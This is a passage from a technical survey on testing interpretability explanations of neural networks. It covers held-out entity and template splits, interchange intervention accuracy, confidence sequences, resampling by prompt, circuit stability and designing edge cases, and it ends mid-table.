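The extra training added 8.3 points on new templates but only 3.6 on new entities, so the learned rotation was probably partly specific to the entities in the fitting data. The order of the table at the start of this section is only rough, because new entities were harder than new templates for the best method.

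Holding out entities also helped show where the network stores the attributes. The subspaces that the improved version of DAS found in early layers failed on new entities, but from about layer 8, the swaps transferred to new cities much better. The early layers probably record mostly the city's name and have not yet retrieved its country, so the map can fit the data only by memorizing which names go with which countries. A test on familiar cities could have wrongly suggested that the early layers contain a country variable, when that information was only in the map.

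The same data can support a weaker test. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to choose which tokens and which subspace to swap, given a description such as "the country of a city". On *RAVEL* with Llama3-8B, it scored 84.7 on average, against 76.0 for the improved version of DAS. The fitting and test prompts did not overlap, but the fitting data covered all 3,552 cities in *RAVEL*, including the 3,374 in the test. The gain was therefore measured on new prompts about familiar cities, and we can't compare it directly with the Entity scores above.

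Sun and colleagues also describe a shortcut that no such split would reveal. If the base sentence asks for Vienna's country and the instruction is to swap the latitude, the right output is still "Austria". Their network had access to the attribute the sentence asked for, and it learned to make no swap when that attribute differed from the one in the instruction. It got these cases right without separating latitude from country. The shortcut works equally well for a new city or a new sentence, because every input in the data has the same structure. Sun and colleagues removed it by hiding the part of the sentence that mentions the attribute.

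*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines several kinds of novelty in one split. For indirect object identification, the task with Juana, Kristi and the mango, it divides 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four non-overlapping groups, with 10,000 examples generated from each. One group is for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for public testing. The fourth is private, and researchers must submit their alignments to get a score on it.

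This design is demanding, but Mueller and colleagues ran their variable-finding methods for this task only on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They scored each method by its squared error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name to the other. For the variable that records the name's position, DAS had an error of 2.20, compared with 2.45 for swapping the full outputs of the relevant parts of the model. For the variable that records which name it is, the errors were 2.08 and 2.82.

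*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions or small neural networks substantially improved results in a later competition on the benchmark. A private test set stops entrants from tuning their methods to the test, but it can't rule out that a flexible map is performing the computation credited to the network. Results like these therefore need the untrained-network baseline too.

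### New values of the variable

A random split of cities rarely holds out a whole country. After some filtering, Huang, Tao and colleagues had 3,125 *RAVEL* cities from 158 countries, about 20 per country, including 34 in Japan. If half of the cities are randomly chosen for fitting, the chance that none of them is Japanese is about one in 17 billion. The test then uses new Japanese cities from a country already seen in fitting, so a map that had learned a separate code for each of the 158 countries could pass it.

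A researcher would test new values by moving every city in some countries to the test set. In the addition example, this means fitting the alignment on partial sums up to 9 and testing it on larger ones. If the network stores the sum as a distance along some direction, a linear map should extend to the larger sums. A map that had learned a separate code for each sum would have no code for sums it wasn't fitted on, such as 12.

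A variable that is only ever true or false has no new values to hold out, but the researcher can change what makes it true. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale*, an early study of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise. They found support for an algorithm that checks whether the price is above the lower bound, and for another that checks both bounds. They found the alignments with a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

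They then refitted the lower-bound alignment using only the range from $5.49 to $8.49, and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. These ranges were well chosen, because a subspace that merely recorded whether the price exceeded about $5.49 would have given the wrong value for nearly every price inside the new range. They also ran two further tests of the algorithm with both bounds, one with irrelevant text before the instruction and one that asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

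| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds, original instruction | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Both bounds, irrelevant text added | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Both bounds, "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Lower bound, range used in fitting | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lower bound, new range | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each IIA is the highest across all the layers and tokens tested, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, since the best location could differ between tests. Wu and colleagues also compared the whole pattern of scores with that from the main experiments. The correlation was 0.99 with irrelevant text, 0.94 with the new range and 0.87 with the new answer words. With the new answer words, the patterns differed most in the final layers, where the model is presumably preparing to output a particular word.

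These tests also exposed a false alignment. In a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, the search reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but the IIA fell to zero on the changed inputs.

### What researchers have held out so far

| Study | Model | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues (months) | Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Sentences |
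| Sutter and colleagues (names) | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Sentences and names |
| Huang, Wu and colleagues (*RAVEL*) | Llama2-7B | Entities or templates, in separate tests |
| Mueller and colleagues (mango task) | GPT-2 Small, 117 million | Names, objects, places and templates together |
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca, 7 billion | Price range, context or answer words |
| Huang, Tao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wording, language, symbols or examples |

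Among these studies, the largest model tested on one of the stronger splits has 8 billion parameters. Huang, Tao and colleagues also ran one of their tasks on a 13-billion-parameter model, but did not change the type of input. In the 2026 studies, Feucht and colleagues held out pairs on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the language model that Chang and colleagues tested, Gemma-2-2B, has about 2 billion parameters. All of these models are small compared with those that companies now deploy, and the results may not carry over.

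### Why no finite test guarantees the next input

An alignment can satisfy the formal condition for a causal abstraction on every allowed input and still be wrong about the network. Imagine a tiny network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. It copies X₁ into an internal variable and outputs that variable, so X₂ has no effect. Suppose the only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone now proposes that the network copies X₂. They align the explanation's input with X₂ and its intermediate variable with the internal one. The explanation correctly predicts every value on both allowed inputs, as well as the effect of setting the internal variable to 0 or 1. But on the input (1, 0), it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

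One response is to attach a condition to the explanation, such as "this holds when X₁ equals X₂". The predictions are then correct, but the explanation is still wrong about the cause. A researcher who relied on it to control the network would change X₂ and see no effect.

Real data can have the same problem. If the fitting data only has cities in France, Japan and Italy, country and language always change together, and a subspace that stores the language can be mistaken for one that stores the country. Cities in Brazil and Portugal would separate the two, because they differ in country but share a language. In *RAVEL*, country and language were among the hardest pairs of attributes to separate for all five methods that learned from labelled data.

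Removing such coincidences helps but can't provide a guarantee. If a network passes every test on some finite set of inputs, a second network could contain all of the first, plus a final step that adds 1 to the answer whenever the input is outside that set. Swaps between inputs in the set never trigger the extra step, so both networks get identical results on every test, even though they disagree on every input outside the set. The test results alone therefore can't show which network the researcher has.

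To get from the tested inputs to new ones, a researcher has to add assumptions, and different assumptions justify different conclusions:

- If future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and the test inputs are an independent random sample from it, the test score estimates the average score on future inputs. It doesn't cover any particular input, and it doesn't cover a new template or language.
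- If the features that the network might be using vary independently in the test data, a good score makes it unlikely that the explanation has confused one of them with another. This only works for features that the researcher has thought of.
- If the network handles the new inputs with the same mechanism, and the alignment map still picks out the right part of the internal state, the explanation carries over to them, even when they look quite different.

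Most people rely on the third assumption when they use an explanation to predict behaviour in new situations. It is plausible because a network has limited capacity and can't store a separate rule for every input. But networks also learn exceptions, so the assumption needs testing in each case.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues turned this assumption into a test. If a network usually solves a task with a certain mechanism, it is likely to answer incorrectly on new inputs where that mechanism breaks down. An explanation that has located the mechanism should therefore help predict which new inputs the network will answer correctly.

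Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows in the city task:

1. Run the model on a new input, such as a question about Osaka in a new format, and record its answer and the part of its internal state aligned with the country.
2. Copy that part into several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the model now gives the answer it gave for Osaka.
4. If it usually does, predict that the answer was right. Otherwise, predict that it was wrong.

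The method does not use the correct answer for Osaka. It relies on the assumption that an answer produced through the country variable should carry over to other sentences, while one produced by some accident of the new format should not.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten changes to the inputs, most of which made the model noticeably less accurate. For example, writing the names in the mango task in Chinese cut its accuracy from 98% to 83%. In each case, half of the test inputs were ones the model got wrong. The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing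 scores 0.5.

| Change to the input | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different currency symbol in the price task | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names in the mango task | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Only cities in Suriname as worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| A misleading extra option in multiple-choice questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

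Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The probe's results show how little an ordinary held-out test can reveal. In the price task, the probe scored 0.955 on held-out inputs of the usual kind, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With a different currency symbol, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856.

Predicting whether a network will answer unmodified questions correctly tests an explanation differently from IIA. IIA measures the same agreement that DAS optimizes, but DAS does not try to fit the network's accuracy on unmodified questions. Also, researchers usually calculate IIA only on inputs that the network gets right, whereas predicting mistakes requires inputs that it gets wrong.

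Across different alignments, a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally went with better prediction of the model's mistakes, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. When two alignments have a similar IIA, they prefer the one that predicts mistakes better.

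A poor prediction score doesn't refute an alignment, because a variable can be real and correctly located even if the model's errors arise later in the computation. Counterfactual simulation should also miss some errors of fact. If the model consistently represents a city as being in the wrong country, that country will carry over to other sentences, and the method will classify the answer as correct. It also needs a fairly complete high-level model. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where the known mechanism only covers choosing among the options, the method did no better than the model's confidence.

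### Reading a failure on held-out inputs

A low IIA on new inputs may mean that the map overfitted, that the high-level model is wrong for those inputs, or that the network can't do the task on them. To tell these apart, a researcher can run the network without any swap and then refit the map.

Running the network without a swap shows how often it answers the new inputs correctly. If it often fails, a low IIA is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the high-level model describes how to solve the task correctly. Wu and colleagues tested their two-bound algorithm separately on prices that Alpaca classified correctly and on 1,000 that it misclassified. The best IIA was 0.88 on the correctly classified prices and 0.71 on the misclassified ones.

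Researchers commonly drop inputs that the network answers incorrectly before testing, as both *RAVEL* and *MIB* do. This is reasonable if they also report how many inputs are left. If a network answers only a fifth of the questions in a new template correctly, a high IIA on that fifth doesn't show that the explanation covers the whole template.

If the network answers the new inputs correctly, the researcher should first check that the swap is in the right place, since a new template can move the relevant word and a name in another language may take up more tokens. The next step is to refit the same class of map, for the same algorithm, on half of the new inputs and test it on the other half. If the refitted map succeeds, a joint fit on the old and new inputs shows whether one map can work for both. If it fails, the researcher can test a rival algorithm on the same data with the same class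 of map.

| Network's answers on the new inputs | Same algorithm, refitted map | Further result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | Not informative | – | The network fails the task there |
| Right | Succeeds | One map works for old and new inputs | The original map overfitted |
| Right | Succeeds | Only separate maps work | The network stores the variable differently there |
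| Right | Fails | A rival algorithm succeeds | The high-level model is wrong there |
| Right | Fails | No rival succeeds | Undecided |

Each refit is another opportunity to overfit, so it needs its own held-out inputs and its own run on an untrained network.

Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when a model adds two-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-8B gets 96% of these additions right, and they tested only swaps between inputs that it answered correctly, so its own mistakes can't explain a low score. Yet the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that distributed alignment search (DAS) reached in any layer was 65%. They suggest that the model may have no such variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate.

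## How many tests to run and how to report the score

Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible swaps, and a different sample would give a slightly different IIA. But they typically report IIA as a single number with no indication of its uncertainty, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions:

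$$F \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; i\sim\Pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{N_i(x)=A_i(x)\}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the rule for drawing base inputs, and $\Pi$ is the rule for drawing interventions, including which variables to swap and where the replacement values come from. $N_i(x)$ and $A_i(x)$ are the outputs of the network and the high-level model after the intervention. The measured IIA estimates $F$, the score that infinitely many tests would give.

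### The choice of swaps changes the score

The leaky "and" network shows how much depends on $\Pi$. It scored 81.25% across all 32 of its possible swaps, so that score has no sampling error.

| Swaps included | Number | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 81.25% |
| Only those whose source differs from the base | 24 | 75% |
| Only those that should change the base's answer | 8 | 50% |
| Only those that should give True | 8 | 25% |

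Each of these tests is reasonable, and the third is especially useful because an alignment to a part of the network that doesn't influence the answer would score zero on it. But it can't detect swaps that change the answer when it should stay the same, so researchers should report it alongside the overall score.

Asiaee measured the effect of $\Pi$ in a network that classifies over 98% of handwritten digits correctly. The proposed explanations were smaller versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and replaced each kept neuron's value with its value from the second image, with probability $p$. The test then checked whether the original and the smaller network chose the same digit. These are the scores with 256 neurons:

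| How the smaller network was made | IIA at p = 0.5 | IIA at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the neurons whose values vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merging neurons with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keeping neurons at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

Asiaee counts a score as certified at 0.90 when the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 0.90. None of the 12 smaller networks met that standard at a swap probability of 0.5, but several did at 0.1, including all three in the table. A fourth method, which removed neurons outright, never met the standard.

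A swap replaces about 128 of the 256 values when the swap probability $p$ is 0.5, and about 26 when it is 0.1. At $p$ = 0.5, the resulting mixture of two images may be unlike any state the network normally produces. The first network can score 99% or 69% depending on $p$, so neither score means much unless $p$ is reported with it.

The score can also depend on how outputs are compared. At $p$ = 0.5, one explanation scored 0.674 when Asiaee compared only the chosen digits, and 0.578 when Asiaee compared the probabilities given to all ten digits. At 0.2 and below, the choice made no detectable difference. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, from mild to severe. Researchers should choose this family before seeing the scores, or they may be tempted to present the distribution with the most flattering score as the main result.

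### Fixing the number of tests in advance

If the researcher decides on the number of tests $n$ beforehand and draws them independently, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

| Margin at 95% confidence | Tests needed |
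|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 185 |
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.02 | 4,612 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 44% more, from 738 to 1,060 at a margin of ±0.05.

The inequality holds for any score between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, and an IIA near 1 varies much less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for right-or-wrong results is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$ at a measured score $s$. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so 738 tests at an IIA of 0.95 give a margin of about ±0.016.

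This formula breaks down when failures are very rare. If all 512 tests succeed, it gives a margin of zero, yet the true failure rate could easily be 0.5%. Exact binomial intervals avoid this problem and, for the same result, put the failure rate below about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

### Checking the results as they come in

People often check the score after 100 tests, then after 500, and stop when it looks good enough. Each check gives a lucky run another chance to cross the threshold, and the intervals above are valid only if the score is checked once.

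A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The first test gets about 3%, the second 0.76%, and the shares keep shrinking so that their total never exceeds 5%. By test 5,000, the share is about one in 800 million, so the interval has to be wide. Its margin is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 if the number of tests had been fixed at 5,000 in advance. Reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,170 tests, compared with 738 when the number is fixed in advance.

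*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method that greatly reduces this burden. The researcher makes imaginary bets against each possible value of the true score, on terms that would be fair if that value were correct. If the researcher wins a lot of money betting against a value, that value is probably wrong.

Suppose the researcher starts with one unit of money and bets against a true IIA of 0.90. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.05 after each success and by 0.55 after each failure. If the IIA really is 0.90, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the researcher should expect no profit. The chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks. If the explanation never fails, the money passes 20 units after 62 tests, and the researcher can rule out 0.90. Real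 versions of the method adjust the size of the bet using earlier results.

Asiaee compared the two kinds of confidence sequence on the digit network at $p$ = 0.1, again with 256 neurons.

| Smaller network | Certified at | Tests, simple sequence | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable neurons | 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged neurons | 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Most variable neurons | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
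| Merged neurons | 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |

Across the experiments, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30, partly because the simple sequence uses many more tests than necessary. An exact binomial test with the number of tests fixed in advance would need only 29 successes in a row to rule out an IIA of 0.90 or below at the 5% level. Betting takes about twice as many tests, a modest increase given that it lets the tester stop at any time.

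Asiaee also tried to break the guarantee by checking after every ten tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 such runs.

### Oversampling suspected failures

A researcher who suspects that certain swaps are more likely to fail may want to test more of them. The plain average of the results would then no longer estimate the original score. To correct this, the researcher can weight each result by the probability of choosing that swap under the original rule, divided by its probability under the rule actually used.

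Suppose a tenth of the swaps in the months task are suspect because the count runs past December. The researcher draws 70% of the tests by the original rule and 30% from the suspect swaps. Suspect swaps then make up 37% of the tests, and each gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27. The others get 0.90/0.63, or about 1.43. If 40% of suspect swaps fail and 2% of the others do, 1,000 tests yield about 161 failures, compared with 58 if all the tests were drawn by the original rule. The unweighted IIA would be about 84%, while the weighted IIA would average 94.2%, which is the correct value.

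Mixing in the original rule caps the weights at $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tests drawn from the special rule. A failure can still have a weight above one, and the interval must allow for this. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the margin of the simple sequence grows by 43%, so the same precision takes about twice as many tests.

Asiaee compared random sampling with two other rules. One always favoured neurons with large weights into the next layer. The other updated its choices after every 100 tests, based on which neurons had been involved in failures. The numbers below are medians from five runs.

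| Task | Random sampling | Fixed rule | Updated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a poor explanation is below 0.70 | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a good explanation is at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

The updated rule exposed the poor explanation faster than the fixed rule in all five runs, though its median was no better than random sampling's. Both rules made it slower to certify the good explanation. Random sampling could easily expose the poor explanation, because that explanation failed on nearly half of the tests. Oversampling should help more when failures are rare, but this comparison didn't test that. For now, it makes sense to use random sampling for the headline score and a separate set of targeted tests to collect failures.

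### Comparing explanations and searching many sites

To compare two rival explanations, a researcher should test both on the same swaps and analyse the difference between their results on each swap. Some swaps are hard for both explanations, and pairing the results removes this shared variation from the comparison.

Suppose explanation A is right on 920 of 1,000 swaps and explanation B on 900. If they were tested on separate samples, the 2-point difference would be inconclusive, because its margin of error would be about 2.5 points. But if both were tested on the same swaps, they might disagree on only 40, with A right on 30 and B on 10. The margin would then fall to about 1.2 points, and A would be clearly ahead on this distribution. Asiaee found a real difference of this kind in the digit network at $p$ = 0.5, where merging neurons beat keeping random ones by 3.3 points. The margin was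 1.6 points with betting and 6.7 with the simple sequence, so the difference was conclusive only with betting.

Searching many places in the network can also produce false matches. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested so many spots that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some parts of the internal state appeared to track whether film reviews were positive.

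An alignment search can easily cover 32 layers and four subspace sizes, which makes 128 candidates. If every candidate had a true IIA of 0.80 and the researcher tested each on its own 500 swaps, the best score would average about 0.85 by chance. The researcher can correct for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For a margin of ±0.05, this raises the number of tests per candidate from 738 to 1,708. Alternatively, the researcher can score the chosen candidate on fresh inputs, as Chang and colleagues did, which takes only 738 tests for the final score.

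A network with random weights needs to go through the same search as the trained network, including the choice of the best site. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 randomized networks put through this search, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. With only one randomized network, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2.

### Pairs that share prompts

These calculations all assume independent tests, but pairs that share a prompt are not independent. In the earlier split of the months task, 37 held-out prompts gave 1,332 ordered pairs. One prompt with an unusual internal state can spoil 72 of them, 36 where it is the base and 36 where it is the source.

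If a researcher draws pairs at random from the 37 prompts, the interval correctly describes only the average over all 1,332 pairs of those prompts, which the researcher could find exactly by running them all. It doesn't describe how much the score might change with 37 other prompts. To get 738 fully independent pairs, the researcher would need 1,476 different prompts.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula for the variance of an average over data with this kind of structure:

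$$\frac{\nu_A\,\sigma_A^2+\nu_B\,\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

Here, $\sigma_A^2$ is the variation due to the base prompt, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variation due to the source prompt, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variation. The multipliers $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ measure how often prompts recur, and both are 36. The ordinary formula in effect sets them to 1, which gives a margin of ±1.4 points for the 1,332 pairs at an IIA of 0.93. If base and source prompts each account for a tenth of the variation, the correct margin is about ±3.9 points.

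Social scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) found in simulations that standard errors are far too small when they ignore that pairs share members. In the simulations in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (Gueyap Kounga, 2023), nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 units and 29% with 200. Adding units lowered this rate because the number of pairs grew much faster than the number of independent units. Resampling whole units raised it to 90–94%.

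For IIA, resampling by prompt works as follows:

1. Run each pair once and store the result in a table with a row for each base and a column for each source.
2. Draw 37 prompts from the 37 at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Collect the stored results for all pairs among the drawn prompts, counting a result twice if its base appears twice, and leaving out pairs of a prompt with itself.
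4. Calculate the IIA.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

This doesn't require running the network again. If the bases and sources come from separate sets of prompts, the researcher draws from each set independently, as Owen does with rows and columns.

Prompts can also be related to each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual phrasings, because different phrasings of one question are not independent. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one. Likewise, testing an explanation on thousands of sentences from ten templates gives only ten independent pieces of evidence about new templates. Miller suggests reporting the number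 of groups next to the number of questions, so a report on the months task would give both the 1,332 pairs and the 37 prompts.

Sometimes no interval is appropriate. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compared two ways of selecting model components, using four arrangements of symbols in the prompt. Three of the arrangements always produced the same prompts, so repeated runs could not show how the result would vary with new ones. The paper gave an interval only for the fourth, which placed the symbols in random order.

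### How much the explanation itself varies

These intervals treat the alignment as fixed, but fitting it to different examples might have produced a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this problem for circuits, which researchers often find by scoring every connection in a network and keeping the most important ones. They repeated the whole search on 100 resamples of the data, using three language tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters.

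The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when the examples were resampled with replacement. Two circuits with 25 connections each would have about that overlap if they shared 18. Each resample leaves out over a third of the original examples, which may exaggerate how much the circuits vary. With fresh datasets from the same source, the overlap was 0.79.

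Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about comparing years, one version of the search found a circuit with 28 connections and another found one with 10, and the two circuits had only three connections in common. Yet their error rates were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. A precise score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced the variation between samples with a better way of scoring connections. Variation between templates remained, which they attribute to the model using different circuits for differently worded prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for choosing singular or plural verbs fell into two groups with almost no overlap. An average over templates may then describe a mixture that the model never uses, so separate scores for each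 template are more informative.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their results don't show whether learned rotations vary as much. A researcher can find out by refitting the rotation on resampled prompts and new random seeds, then reporting the spread of the held-out scores. The researcher can also compare the subspaces from two fits with $\lVert R_1^{\top}R_2\rVert_F^2/k$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ hold the $k$ directions from each fit and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $R_1^{\top}R_2$. This measure equals 1 when the subspaces are identical and averages about 0.002 for two random eight-dimensional subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state.

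## Designing edge cases that could break the explanation

An IIA is an average, so even a precisely estimated one can hide a complete failure on rare inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs have some feature, such as a repeated name, and the explanation fails on every pair in which the base or the source has it. The probability that neither input in a random pair has the feature is 0.99 × 0.99, so the IIA is still about 98%. In 512 tests, the researcher would see about ten failures and might dismiss them as noise.

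If the feature occurs in 0.1% of inputs, 512 random pairs will contain no failures about 36% of the time. If it occurs in 1% of inputs but causes a failure only when both the base and the source have it, one pair in 10,000 fails, and 512 random pairs have a 5% chance of containing a failure.

Writing rare inputs on purpose takes much less work than finding them by random sampling. If an explanation fails on a tenth of input pairs of a given type, testing 50 independent pairs of that type will reveal at least one failure 99.5% of the time.

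### Building the hard pairs

To find edge cases, the researcher starts from the high-level model and lists the values that each variable can take, the combinations that ordinary inputs never produce, and the assumptions behind each rule. Seven types of pair cover most of the ways an explanation can be wrong.

| Type of pair | Example | False explanation it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The swap should change the answer | A starting month of October replaces April | The aligned part has no effect on the answer |
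| The swap should not change the answer | Two additions with the same partial sum | The aligned part holds something other than the variable |
| The swap creates a combination that never occurs | A price that fails both bounds | The rule for combining the variables is wrong |
| Values at the ends and in the middle of a range | The first, tenth and last items in a list | The rule works only near the ends |
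| Ties, repeats and empty cases | Both names appear twice, or the number of months to add is zero | The rule depends on a difference that is usually there |
| Variables that usually go together come apart | Two cities with different countries and the same language | The variable is really its usual companion |
| The network answers incorrectly | "Six months after October" gives March | The explanation describes a sound method and omits a faulty one |

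For each type of edge case, the researcher writes roughly 50 pairs from different prompts and records the high-level model's prediction for each before running the network. The alignment stays fixed throughout. Each type gets its own score, separate from the main IIA.

Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged are easy to neglect but can be very informative. In the addition example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (2, 1, 5). The partial sum is 3 in both, so swapping it should leave the answer at 6. If the aligned part holds only the first number, the answer will be 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If it holds the total of all three numbers, the answer will be the source's total, 8.

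Swaps can separate rules that agree on all ordinary inputs by creating combinations of check results that no ordinary input produces. In the price task, no price is both below the lower bound and above the upper bound, so at least one of the two checks always passes. "Say yes if both checks pass" and "say yes if both checks give the same result" therefore give the same answer for every price. But swapping a failed lower-bound check into a base input that fails the upper-bound check makes both checks fail, so the first rule predicts "no" and the second predicts "yes". Failures on such pairs need careful interpretation, since the swap may also create an internal state that the network never reaches by itself.

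### Repeated names and wrong answers

The best-known explanation of how a language model solves the mango task comes from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 Small. In their explanation, the model lists the names in the sentence, discards any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. This works on the original sentences because the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's appears once.

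Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a few words so that both names appeared twice. The algorithm discards repeated names, so it has nothing to output, but GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name with about 89% confidence. They also wrote sentences that mention the receiver three times and the giver twice, and tested both the full network and the circuit that supposedly carries out the algorithm. The scores are the log of the odds in favour of the right name, so 0 means no preference.

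| Sentences | Full network | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Giver twice, receiver once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Giver twice, receiver three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did better than the network it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how they isolated the circuit. They replaced everything outside it with average values, which cut off the parts that detect repeated names from every word except the giver's second mention. Those parts could then detect only the giver, which always steered the circuit to the right answer. Anyone who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would have concluded that the explanation generalizes well.

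A fresh search on the new sentences found circuits that reused every component of the original circuit and most of its connections (92% in one case and 85% in the other). So the edge case refuted the algorithm, but the original search had found largely the right parts of the network. When an explanation fails, it is useful to judge the algorithm and the choice of components separately.

Inputs that the model gets wrong can reveal mechanisms that an explanation leaves out. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' mistakes in closing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. An explanation that includes only the sound mechanisms can look complete on inputs that the model gets right.

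A wrong answer can also help locate the error. Suppose a model outputs March for "six months after October", when the answer is April. The researcher copies the model's stored starting month from this prompt into "two months after April". If the model now outputs December, it had stored October correctly and the mistake arose elsewhere. If it outputs November, it had probably stored September. This doesn't work for tasks that the model always fails, and *Failure by Interference* excludes those because its method needs some correct answers for comparison.

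Hard pairs seem to matter less for fitting an alignment than for testing it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* separately varied how bases and sources were paired and what the model was trained to output, and found that careful pairing alone helped little. For the paper's own method, removing the filter that keeps only correctly answered inputs lowered the score on Gemma-2-2B only from 90.2 to 89.3. This is some reason to think researchers could include incorrectly answered inputs more often.

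### An explanation that failed in the middle of a list

If a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, a language model can answer the question "Who loves pie?" Earlier studies supported a positional account, in which the model identifies that pie is in the second clause, stores that position, and then uses it to retrieve the name. Most of the good evidence came from lists of two or three clauses.

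Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on lists of up to 20 clauses. They considered two other mechanisms that the model might use. In the lexical mechanism, it stores the word in the question and looks for the clause that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, it stores a pointer to the answer itself.

On most prompts all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the researchers built pairs that pull them apart.

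| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question is about |
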